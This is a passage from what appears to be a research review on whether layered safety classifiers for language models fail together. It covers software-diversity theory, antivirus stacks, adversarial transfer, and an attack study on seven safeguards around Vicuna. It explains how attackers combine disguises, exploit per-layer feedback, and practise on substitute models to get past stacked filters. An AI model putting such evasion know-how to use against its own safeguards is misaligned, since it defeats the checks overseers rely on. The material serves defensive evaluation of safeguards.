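At much lower failure rates, variation in difficulty can matter even when the hardest cases are fairly easy. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 0.02%, in which even the hardest inputs caused only one program in ten to fail. An engineer who assumed independence would conclude that majority voting among five versions could bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Accounting for the variation in difficulty raises the number of versions needed to 17.

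With majority voting, adding versions can also make a wrong majority more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. A veto arrangement doesn't have this problem.

### Difficulty depends on how developers build the classifiers

Littlewood and colleagues stress that an attempt's difficulty depends on the development process as well as the attempt itself, because a different process produces a different population of programs. Romanised Telugu, for example, may be very hard for classifiers trained mostly on English but easy for those trained on Indian social media.

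The model also accounts for shared ingredients, such as a written policy. Suppose that one policy writer in five would forget a certain chemical, and that a classifier misses requests about the chemical if and only if its policy omits it. If two companies write their policies independently, both classifiers miss such a request with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both classifiers use the same policy, the probability is 20%. The request's difficulty is 0.2 before anyone writes the policy, but either 0 or 1 once a company has settled on one policy for all its classifiers. Sharing an ingredient pushes difficulties towards these extremes, which increases their variance and therefore the probability of joint misses.

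Testing also changes how difficult each case is. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They think this makes sense because people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. If red-teamers and classifier developers overlook the same kind of request, retraining on red-team findings will leave those requests as hard to detect as before.

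The model describes averages over many possible pairs, so it can't predict the joint miss rate of two particular classifiers. Two programs from the same population might happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee say this wouldn't contradict their theorem, just as two heads in two tosses wouldn't show that a coin is biased. A developer who has measured the joint miss rate of an actual pair should use that figure.

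Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can rarely estimate difficulty for a new program because they would need many independently developed versions of it. Classifier developers can estimate it more easily by running, say, 20 existing classifiers on the same attempts and counting how many miss each one. If 16 miss an attempt, its estimated difficulty for that group is 0.8. But developers can't tell from the count whether the attempt would be hard for any classifier or whether those 16 share a flaw, and Yang could only narrow difficulty's share of the correlation between language-model judges to between 32% and 62%.

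### Making the methods different

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same kind of process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, ask what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods, which engineers call forced diversity. For example, one team might have to use a different programming language or testing method from the other.

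Each method now has its own difficulty for each attempt, θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B. On a particular attempt, both classifiers miss with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over all attempts gives

joint miss rate = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average miss rates of the two methods. The covariance has replaced the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. It is negative when attempts that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other. The pair then misses fewer attempts together than independent classifiers would.

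Using different methods also helps somewhat when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_A θ_B can't exceed the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair's joint miss rate is therefore no higher than the average of the joint miss rates for a pair of A classifiers and a pair of B classifiers. But if method B is much weaker, two A classifiers may still be best.

An input and an output classifier can show how negative covariance might arise. Suppose that 10% of attempts disguise the request, another 10% disguise the answer, and 80% disguise neither. The input classifier has a difficulty of 0.82 on disguised requests and 0.02 on everything else. The output classifier has 0.82 on disguised answers and 0.02 on everything else. Each again misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate is

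0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0036

or 0.36%, about a third of what independence would give. These classifiers vary in difficulty exactly as much as those that jointly missed 6.8%. The only change is that different attempts are hard for each.

The advantage is easily lost. If each disguise still appears in 10% of attempts but 1% of all attempts use both, the joint miss rate rises to 1%, the same as for independent classifiers. If every disguised attempt uses both, the joint miss rate returns to 6.8%. Testing the classifiers separately would not reveal the change, because each one's own miss rate stays at 10%. An attacker can choose to combine the disguises, as in the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found.

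Under this model, two classifiers count as independent only if the attempts that are hard for one are no harder than average for the other. This must hold across the mix of attempts that users actually send, including unusual ones such as romanised Telugu. The classifiers must also have no other link. If two teams use different methods but copy labels from the same faulty source, their classifiers' misses on a given attempt can coincide, even though the model treats those misses as independent.

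Littlewood and Miller also tried to connect differences in method with differences in failures by representing a method as a series of decisions. They show that methods with different decisions are likely to produce versions that behave differently. Their result gives some theoretical support to design checklists such as the NRC's, although a checklist doesn't measure the covariance.

Keeping teams apart has drawbacks as well. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus chose diverse software for its A320 family. An AI company that separated its classifier teams might slow the spread of news about a jailbreak.

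### Stacks of antivirus engines

Antivirus software is the closest precedent for using several detectors against material made to do harm. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, compares antivirus engines with the diverse barriers used in safety-critical industries and notes that evidence of how well such diversity works is rare.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used 1,599 malware samples that a network of decoy computers had collected over 178 days in 2008. For up to 30 days after collecting a sample, the system sent it daily to VirusTotal, which ran it through 32 antivirus engines with up-to-date signatures (the patterns an engine uses to recognise known malware). Each engine faced up to 47,970 tests. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, by Gashi, Stankovic and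 colleagues, had earlier examined the gains from pairs of engines, and the 2011 paper extended this to larger groups.

The team first removed the six engines that missed more than 10% of tests, because including them would have made diversity look better than it was. None of the other 26 caught everything, and the best missed about 0.03%. The team then examined every combination of engines and counted a detection if any engine in it raised an alarm, as in a veto arrangement. The last column of this table is the product of the highest miss rates that the published bands allow.

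| Engines | Combinations | Caught everything | Missed 0.1% or more | Most that could do so if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 25% | 131 | 45 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52% | 324 | 0 |
| 5 | 65,780 | 87% | 444 | 0 |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% | 1 | 0 |

Adding engines greatly reduced misses. Ten of the single engines missed between 1% and 10% of tests, while even the worst pair missed less than 1%. Every combination of 15 engines caught every test.

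The engines did not fail independently. Each of the 26 missed less than 10% of tests, so if their failures were independent, any three would all miss the same test less than 0.1% of the time. Yet 324 combinations of three all missed at least 0.1% of tests. Under independence, a pair could reach 0.1% only if both engines were among the ten weakest, which allows at most 45 pairs, but 131 pairs did. One combination of ten engines also reached 0.1%, when independent failures would put the rate below one in ten billion.

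The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the engines complement each other. Two independent engines that each missed 0.3% of tests would be expected to miss the same one less than once in 47,970 tests, so a pair's clean record could easily be luck. The same files were also tested day after day, so a joint miss rate of 0.1%, or about 48 tests, could come from just two files. Some malware also rewrites itself as it spreads, so several of the 1,599 samples may have been versions of one program.

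Part of the benefit of combining engines came from timing. A signature engine usually misses new malware until its vendor writes a signature. Vendors take different amounts of time to do this, so a combination of engines is exposed only until the fastest one finishes. Classifiers don't depend on signatures in this way, because they are meant to recognise harmful requests that nobody has catalogued. VirusTotal also shares every submitted sample with all the vendors, so the study may have helped several engines learn to detect the same files.

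The study used only malicious files, so it can't show how many false alarms each extra engine would have added. It also tested only the engines' signature components, although antivirus products had other ways of detecting malware. Nobody in the study altered a sample after seeing which engines had caught it, as someone attacking a live classifier stack could.

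## What changes when an attacker chooses the inputs?

A classifier's miss rate is an average over a fixed set of attempts. It predicts what share of later attempts will get through only if those attempts resemble the ones in the set, and an attacker has good reason to send different ones.

Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 1,000 attempts in a test. If 10,000 similar attempts arrive in a year, about 10 will get through. Now suppose one person varies an attempt until it passes, which takes about 1,000 tries, and then reuses the successful wording for other harmful requests. If the wording works for those too, most of the remaining 9,000 attempts could get through, even though the same classifier would still miss only 1 in 1,000 attempts in the original test.

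A stack's security against an attacker depends on whether any input passes every layer and still gets a harmful answer, and on how much work it takes to find one. Such an input probably exists for any current stack because there are so many possible texts, so the work needed to find it is usually the more useful measure. One example is the number of hours spent on the most successful attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming.

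### The average and the worst case

*SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, shows that the average attack success rate can be far below the worst case. WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, screened nine sets of attacks on the chat model Vicuna-13B. On average, 18.5% of attacks succeeded, but the rate was under 1% for one set and 92% for another. An attacker who knew these rates would use only attacks like those in the 92% set.

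In the same comparison, an average of 50.6% of attempts got past Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. Its worst result, 97%, was on the same set as WildGuard's. Multiplying the two classifiers' averages gives an estimate that 9.4% of attempts would get past both. But if both classifiers faced the same attempts in that set, at least 89% would get past both, because only 8% failed against WildGuard and 3% against Llama Guard.

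Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the difficulty models from software engineering to attacks on computer systems. They recommend measuring each detector separately for each category of attack. With C₁, C₂ and so on for the categories, the joint miss rate is

joint miss rate = P(C₁) × J₁ + P(C₂) × J₂ + …

where P(C₁) is the share of attempts in category 1 and J₁ is the joint miss rate within it. In a test, the developer sets the shares by choosing the test set. In use, attackers set them, and they can put everything into the category with the highest joint miss rate.

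In the earlier example of an input classifier and an output classifier with complementary weaknesses, the joint miss rate was 0.36% because no attempt disguised both the request and the answer. If every attempt disguised both, the rate would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. It could be even higher, because J is an average and attackers can search within a category for the inputs that work best.

Measuring miss rates by category also helps a developer choose a second layer. Littlewood and Strigini want each successive layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. The classifier with the lowest average miss rate may be the wrong choice if it is weak in the same categories as the one already in place.

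### Is probability still the right tool?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply even to deliberate attacks, because the system's owner doesn't know who will attack, what they will try or when they will succeed. The attacker is uncertain too, because she has incomplete knowledge of the system. Some security specialists reject probabilities because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people once made the same objection about software bugs, which are also not random, and that in both cases it confuses how a failure happens with what the owner can predict.

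They conclude that the owner still needs probabilities, but of different events. One measure they suggest is the average time until the first successful intrusion. They count only new intrusions because attackers who find a hole may use it intensively until somebody fixes it. For a classifier stack, the equivalent would be the probability that an attacker with a given budget of time, money and accounts finds an input that works. A miss rate on stored attempts may help estimate this probability, but doesn't provide it.

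The estimate will be better for common kinds of attacker than for rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini expect that data on large numbers of vandals can support forecasts, whereas a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from. A developer may therefore have good figures on people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and very poor figures on a well-funded group seeking a weapon.

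### How feedback changes the cost

Suppose a stack has two layers and one try in 100 gets past each. An attacker who can work on each layer alone needs about 100 tries per layer, or 200 in total.

Now suppose that the attacker learns only whether a try got past both layers, and that a change that helps with one layer may undo her progress on the other. She can't tell when a try has got past just one layer, so she can't build on it. If the layers' misses are independent, each try has a 1/100 × 1/100 chance of getting past both, so she needs about 10,000 tries.

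If an attacker needs n tries to get past each of k layers, she needs k × n tries in total when she can work on the layers one at a time, and n to the power k when she must get past them all at once. Multiplying miss rates therefore describes the number of tries she needs only if she can't split up the search.

Independence also matters. If inputs that pass the first layer pass the second with probability t, an attacker who can see only whether an input passed both layers needs about 100/t tries.

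| The attacker's search | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Works on each layer alone | 200 | 300 |
| Sees only the joint result; misses are independent | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sees only the joint result; each later layer misses half of what reaches it | 200 | 400 |
| Sees only the joint result; all layers miss the same inputs | 100 | 100 |

Hiding each layer's result from an attacker multiplies the effort needed to get past two independent layers by 50. It adds no effort if the second layer misses half of what the first one misses. Secrecy and diversity therefore depend on each other, and a developer who has only one of them can at best add to the attacker's effort rather than multiply it.

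Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example with several servers. If each has its own well-chosen password, an attacker needs only N times the effort to get into N servers, because she can tell when she has guessed each password. The extra servers add almost no effort if they all have the same back door.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested layered defences for language models. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that an attack designed for such defences succeeded 71% of the time against a pipeline where conventional attacks never succeeded. They recommend giving all refusals the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which component blocked a request.

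That advice is hard to follow completely. If a developer shows an answer while the model is writing it and the answer stops partway, the user can infer that the input classifier let the request through. The developer could hide this by holding back the whole answer until every classifier has finished, but then every user would have to wait.

The way developers divide work between classifiers can also make it easier for an attacker to work on each one separately. An input classifier and an output classifier read different text, which is good for diversity but may let an attacker make progress against one without losing it against the other. An exchange classifier scores the request and the answer together, so the attacker has less opportunity to work on them separately. This is a reason to test such designs under attack rather than assume that more diversity always makes attacks harder.

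### Practising on another model

The number of attempts matters partly because the developer can see them. If a developer suspends an account after 50 blocked attempts, an attacker needs about four accounts to make 200 attempts and about 200 accounts to make 10,000. But if she can practise on another model, the developer sees nothing until she submits a finished input.

Practising on another system helps an attacker only if an input developed there transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the model or classifier she is targeting. Transfer also matters within a stack. If she prepares inputs that pass the first classifier, the share that also pass the second is the second classifier's conditional miss rate under that attack.

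The risk is greatest when the attacker can practise on the developer's own classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep their production filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones. This prevents attackers from practising on an exact copy, but a different model may be similar enough to practise on.

### What image classifiers showed before 2025

Researchers first studied transfer in detail on image classifiers. Those models were tiny by today's standards, and researchers altered the images by small numerical amounts, which has no exact equivalent in text. The results can show what makes transfer possible, but the measured rates don't predict how often it happens between language-model classifiers.

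Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, divided a collection of handwritten digits into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 images and trained a separate model on each. Images altered to fool one neural network fooled the others at least 49% of the time. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the figure was over 94%. Attacks therefore often transferred between models that shared no training examples. But all five sets came from the same collection, so they contained the same kinds of digits and handwriting.

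Classifiers that used different methods sometimes did better. When Papernot and colleagues prepared images to attack other kinds of model, a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, depending on which model the images targeted. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47% and 89%. A majority vote of five methods still misclassified up to 44%.

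In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for the reason by counting the independent ways to alter an image so that a network misclassified it. For one simple type of network, they found about 44 on average, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. For a type designed for images, they found about 15, of which only about 2 transferred. Two models can therefore each have many weaknesses but share very few of them.

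They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the points at which a small further change makes a model switch its answer. In one comparison, an image had to change by 1.64 units on average to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. Training the second network on attacks increased that gap to 0.63, which was still small enough for attacks to transfer. An attack that changes an image slightly more than is needed to cross one model's boundary can therefore cross the other's too.

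Tramèr and colleagues proved that some shared weaknesses come from the data. If two classes of image differ on average in some respect, any accurate simple linear classifier will, under certain conditions, be vulnerable to changes in that respect. But they also built a variant of the digit collection on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, although the models were vulnerable to direct attack. Models that do the same task therefore often share weaknesses, but they don't have to.

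Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated two causes of transfer. For a small change of size ε, prepared against a practice model, the increase in the target's error is approximately

increase in error = ε × S × R

S is the target's sensitivity to changes in its input. R measures how closely the change that most affects the practice model matches the change that most affects the target. R is 1 if the two changes match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. If R is 0.3, an attack prepared on the practice model does 30% as much damage as one prepared directly against the target.

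Under the formula, a developer can reduce transfer by making each classifier less sensitive or by making the classifiers sensitive to different things. Only the second makes a stack more diverse. A low transfer rate between two classifiers may therefore mean only that the target classifier is hard to fool, which is good but isn't evidence of independence.

Demontis and colleagues also trained their practice models on examples that the target had never used. The attacks still transferred, even when the practice models had only a fifth as much data. As in the digit experiment, both sets of examples came from the same source.

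### From shared data to shared weaknesses

The argument against sharing training data in a stack is that classifiers trained on similar data learn similar features (the patterns they respond to) and so have similar weaknesses. An attack that exploits a weakness in one classifier will then work on the other.

Safety classifiers share training data often enough to make this a practical worry. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the training data of several openly available classifiers. For both Google's ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, it lists the public dataset HH-RLHF along with each company's own data. A developer who combined the two could have classifiers from different companies, built on different base models, that share some training data, though the list doesn't show how much.

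Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer the best recent evidence that training data can make two models' features more alike. They took three pairs of chat models from different families and trained one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To compare features, they measured how far the two models agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were most alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement rose by 0.14 for one pair (from 0.28 to 0.42) and by between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two. The prompts came from the same collection as the training instructions, so the increase might be smaller on unfamiliar text.

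The evidence linking features to weaknesses is mixed. Angell and colleagues tried 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 models and compared the results for every pair. They found no pair with very similar features and weak transfer, but some pairs with dissimilar features had strong transfer, so different features don't guarantee different weaknesses. Some attempts may be effective against almost every model, like the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's probability model.

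The training experiment is more informative than these comparisons because it changed one model and measured the effect. After training, jailbreaks that worked on the student model were more likely to work on the model it had learned from, even though the student had never received that model's answers to harmful requests. If the same thing happens with safety classifiers, training two of them on the same harmless examples could make their weaknesses more alike, even if their harmful examples differ.

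Training classifiers on attacks may have a similar effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that classifiers hardened this way were sensitive to similar changes even when their architectures differed. Attacks transferred more strongly between hardened classifiers than between pairs that included an ordinary one, where transfer was weak. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that hardened models resist attacks prepared on ordinary models but are surprisingly vulnerable to those prepared on other hardened models.

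Both papers used small numerical changes to the input, so the result may not hold for reworded text. If it does, training every classifier in a stack on the same red-team findings would make each one harder to beat but make their remaining weaknesses more alike. That would be a reason to harden the classifiers in different ways, but not to skip the training, since an ordinary classifier is easier to attack directly.

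The last link, from a shared weakness to a working attack, is the least reliable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks produced harmful answers 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others, even though one might expect a lot of transfer within one company's model family.

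Attacks transferred much better at avoiding a refusal than at getting a harmful answer. When the researchers replayed attacks on other Gemma generations, 44% to 52% avoided a refusal from Gemma 1 or Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% avoided one from Gemma 4. Avoiding a refusal is the closer comparison for a safety classifier, because the classifier only decides whether text may pass. Even the lower success rates for harmful answers, 1.4% to 7.9%, aren't very reassuring, because an attacker would need about 13 to 71 tries on average if each try were independent.

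*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports even less transfer between four image safety classifiers. The attacks altered harmless images to make the classifiers block them. They succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time against the classifier they were prepared for and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time against the others. The paper attributes the difference to the classifiers' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. Although these errors were false alarms rather than misses, they show that classifiers with the same job can have separate weaknesses when an important component differs.

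*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in the other direction. A jailbreak prepared against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 also worked on OPT, a model with a different architecture and only 125 million parameters. One example can't show how often jailbreaks transfer, and such a small model may have had little resistance to them. The paper considers using this kind of transfer for defence, with small models as an early check on requests.

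None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data on safety classifiers. To do that, a researcher could train pairs of classifiers from one base model, with the two training sets in each pair sharing none, half or all of their examples. All the sets would need to be the same size and use the same policy and labelling process. The researcher would then measure how often attacks prepared against one classifier in each pair worked on the other. A search of the literature found no such experiment.

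The closest evidence is Angell and colleagues' training experiment, but it used chat models and varied the source of the answers, not the proportion of examples the models had in common. The older image experiments used separate examples but did not compare them with shared ones. Safeguards can also share things other than data. Most of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had no training data in common, but all of them wrapped the same model.

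A developer therefore can't convert a percentage of shared data into a conditional miss rate. But the evidence suggests that removing duplicate examples is a weak remedy, since models trained on separate examples from one source still shared many weaknesses. Collecting the data from different sources is more promising, but the developer would have to measure whether it helped.

### When attacks transfer poorly

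Low transfer between two classifiers means that inputs prepared against one usually fail to get past the other. An attacker who targets both from the start may still find an input that passes both.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on image classifiers. They combined three detectors of altered images that nobody had designed to work together, and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it, as in a veto arrangement. They then measured how much an attacker had to change an image to succeed. The average change rose by about 60%, from 0.11 on their scale without detectors to 0.18 with all three, but it was still too small to see.

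Attacks transferred between the detectors much more often in one direction than in the other. Images prepared against either of two detectors got past the third 92% and 96% of the time, but images prepared against the third got past the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Transfer tests need to run in both directions, because a developer who tested only images prepared against the third detector would think the detectors complemented each other well, while an attacker could start with one of the other two.

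Even the lowest transfer rates gave the combined system little protection, because He and colleagues designed images to fool all three detectors at once. They also assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the detectors. Someone attacking a commercial chat model knows much less, so the effort required could rise by far more than 60%.

Testing each safeguard separately can also make a stack look weaker than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that far fewer inputs may get past every safeguard at once than one would expect from attacking each safeguard alone. To learn how much effort an attacker would need, a developer has to have people attack the assembled stack.

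## Do stacked safeguards fail together when they are attacked?

Alotaibi and Ahmed used automated searches to attack a stack of seven safeguards, first one at a time and then all together. They say nobody had previously measured whether any two language-model safeguards fail on different inputs. They published the study in August 2026 and have since revised it so heavily that one of its main results has reversed.

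### Seven safeguards around a small model

The stack contains more kinds of safeguard than the stacks Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Five safeguards can block an exchange. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the request and the answer. Two probes read the guarded model's activations, one at an early layer and the other at a middle layer. A likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and a token-anomaly filter blocks text with unusual tokens.

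The other two safeguards change what the model does rather than block anything. A refusal-priming prompt adds text that makes the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a request, then returns one of the refusals if most of the answers are refusals, and one of the non-refusals otherwise.

The researchers mainly attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model with weak safety training, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often. They took 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, each describing one harmful thing a user might ask for. For each behaviour and each safeguard, they searched for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and draw a harmful answer. They ran each search three times with different random numbers, giving 300 attempts per safeguard.

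The larger of the two kinds of search used a median of 720 prompts per behaviour, and the smaller used 24. An attempt succeeded only if the model also gave a harmful answer, so each rate in this table reflects the model's own resistance as well as the safeguard's.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Let through, larger search | Let through, smaller search | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
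| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the larger search. The aggregator helped a little, and the guard model helped a lot. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Vicuna and the larger search.

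### Three different questions

Suppose the behaviour is explaining how to defeat a particular lock. A search against the likelihood filter finds prompt A, which elicits the explanation and gets past the filter. A separate search against the middle-layer probe finds prompt B, which does the same for the probe. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on this behaviour. The first quantity the study measures is how often two safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours in this sense.

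Even if some prompts get past the probe and others get past the filter, no single prompt may get past both. The probe might block the prompts that the filter misses, and the filter might block those that the probe misses. Measuring how often both fail together requires giving the same prompt to both safeguards and recording whether both miss it. The formula that converts an error correlation into a joint miss rate applies to a deployed stack only if the correlation comes from this kind of test.

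The third quantity is how much gets through when the attacker searches for prompts that beat the whole stack. Prompts A and B might both fail against the stack while a third prompt, C, succeeds. There might also be no prompt that beats the whole stack, even if each safeguard is easy to beat alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that nobody had measured these three quantities partly because people confused them with one another. Their own results show that the three can differ widely.

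### The same behaviours succeed with no safeguard at all

To measure the first quantity, the researchers recorded which of the 100 behaviours each search obtained, then correlated these records for every pair of safeguards. The correlation (phi) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model.

These values look like evidence of shared weaknesses. The two probes let through 73% and 75% of the behaviours. If their failures were independent, an attacker would get about 55% past both, but with the measured phi of 0.65, the attacker would get about 67% past both.

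But the researchers also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the correlations between those runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62. At that mean correlation and a success rate of 74%, two unguarded runs both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, the same as for the two probes.

No pair of safeguards exceeded the control by more than 0.03, and ten of the 15 fell below it. The three control values differ from each other by up to 0.09, and the typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.34 wide, so an excess of 0.03 is too small to distinguish from chance.

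The control value is probably high because some behaviours are easy to get from Vicuna and others are hard. To test this, the researchers measured each behaviour's difficulty by how often the search obtained it with no safeguard present. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average phi from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty is the only thing the safeguards share. It predicted an average phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this kind of effect even for detectors whose developers never had contact.

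### Neither independence nor a shared mechanism

The safeguards aren't independent even though they match the control, because independence would require a phi near zero and these values are around 0.6. A developer who multiplied the probes' failure rates would underestimate how often they fail together by 12 percentage points. Those joint failures would do the same harm whether they came from a common blind spot or from easy behaviours.

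The correlations don't show that the safeguards fail for the same reason either. Two runs with no safeguards correlate at 0.62, and shared safeguard weaknesses can't be the cause. A similar correlation between two safeguards therefore can't be evidence that they share a weakness.

A shared mechanism could still exist. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find one because all seven safeguards surround the same model, and earlier research suggested that such a model's safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of its answers. Some association remains after accounting for difficulty. It might come from the shared model, the way the benchmark's prompts were built, or the automated grader that judged every answer. Testing whether the model is responsible would require changing it while keeping the safeguards the same.

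If the safeguards block nothing, we should also expect them to match the control, because a search against either one is effectively another search against the unguarded model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how two safeguards that do stop attacks would overlap.

The two probes illustrate this. They read the same network and learned from the same examples, so they are the pair most likely to share a mechanism, and they have the highest phi in the study. But neither blocked any prompt that the search had prepared against it. The early-layer probe also seems to detect topics more than harm. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the benchmark, it scores the harmful one higher only 64% of the time, but it distinguishes prompts from two harmless collections 87% of the time.

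The pairs that include the guard model have much lower correlations (phi), between 0.01 and 0.11, but a low phi doesn't show that two safeguards fail nearly independently when their miss rates are very different. The guard model missed 3% and the likelihood filter missed 72%, so phi for that pair can't exceed about 0.11, which is the value it had. Essentially everything that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the filter was no use as a backup.

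### Why safeguards that block nothing look perfectly correlated

To measure the second quantity, the researchers collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unguarded model. They gave all 800 prompts to every safeguard and to the unguarded model.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts. The user always received Vicuna's own answer, which was harmful for about 588 prompts and not harmful for 212. The two safeguards therefore had identical records, which give a phi of 1 even if the safeguards have nothing in common.

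If the correlation between a safeguard and the unguarded model is close to 1, the safeguard is changing almost nothing.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Phi with the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.44 |
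| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 |

These values nearly determine the correlations between safeguards. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changes how the model generates its answer or blocks almost everything. For those pairs, the lower of the two values in the last column predicts the pair's phi to within 0.04. A developer who saw only the pair correlations might conclude that the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe detect the same things, when neither was detecting anything.

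The thresholds partly explain this. The researchers set each filter and probe to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. At that setting, four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the attack prompts. With lower thresholds, they would have blocked more, and the correlations could have been quite different.

Counting blocked prompts isn't enough to identify a useful safeguard. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its correlation with the unguarded model was 0.97. Llama-2 would not have given harmful answers to most of those prompts anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would have drawn harmful answers, and its correlation with the unguarded model was 0.52.

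### A transfer matrix with little transfer to explain

The same 800 prompts show whether attacks prepared against one safeguard work on another. This table gives part of the full matrix. Each row is a set of 100 prompts, and each column shows how many succeeded.

| Prompts prepared against | Likelihood filter | Perturbation aggregator | Guard model | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 68% | 58% | 2% | 68% |
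| Perturbation aggregator | 74% | 60% | 1% | 74% |
| Guard model | 78% | 55% | 3% | 78% |
| No safeguard | 76% | 54% | 1% | 76% |

Most numbers in the full matrix are high, which usually suggests that safeguards share weaknesses. The likelihood filter's numbers have a different explanation. Its column is identical to the column for no safeguard, so prompts prepared against other targets "transfer" to the filter because it does nothing to stop them.

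Leaving out the guard model, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they targeted and 69.5% of the time against the others. The gap would be much larger if each search had found a weakness specific to its own safeguard. The safeguard receiving the prompts explains 97.7% of the variance in the matrix, and the search that produced them explains 0.7%.

This part of the study comes from only one of the three runs, so it lacks a control like the one the researchers used for the first quantity. A developer who measures transfer should in any case include a column for the unguarded model. Without that column, the likelihood filter would look highly vulnerable to attacks designed for other safeguards, rather than inactive.

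### What gets through the assembled stack

A developer who has tested safeguards only one at a time can predict the stack's performance by counting the behaviours that got past every one of them. This is more careful than multiplying the safeguards' individual rates, because it uses the observed overlap. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, counting the overlap gives a prediction that 47% of behaviours will get past the stack, while multiplying gives 14%, partly because it counts Vicuna's own resistance six times.

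When the researchers attacked the six safeguards together, 57% of attacks got through. The best single safeguard, the perturbation aggregator, let through 65%. Based on the separate tests, the stack should have improved on the best safeguard by about 17 percentage points, but it improved by about 7.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
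| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
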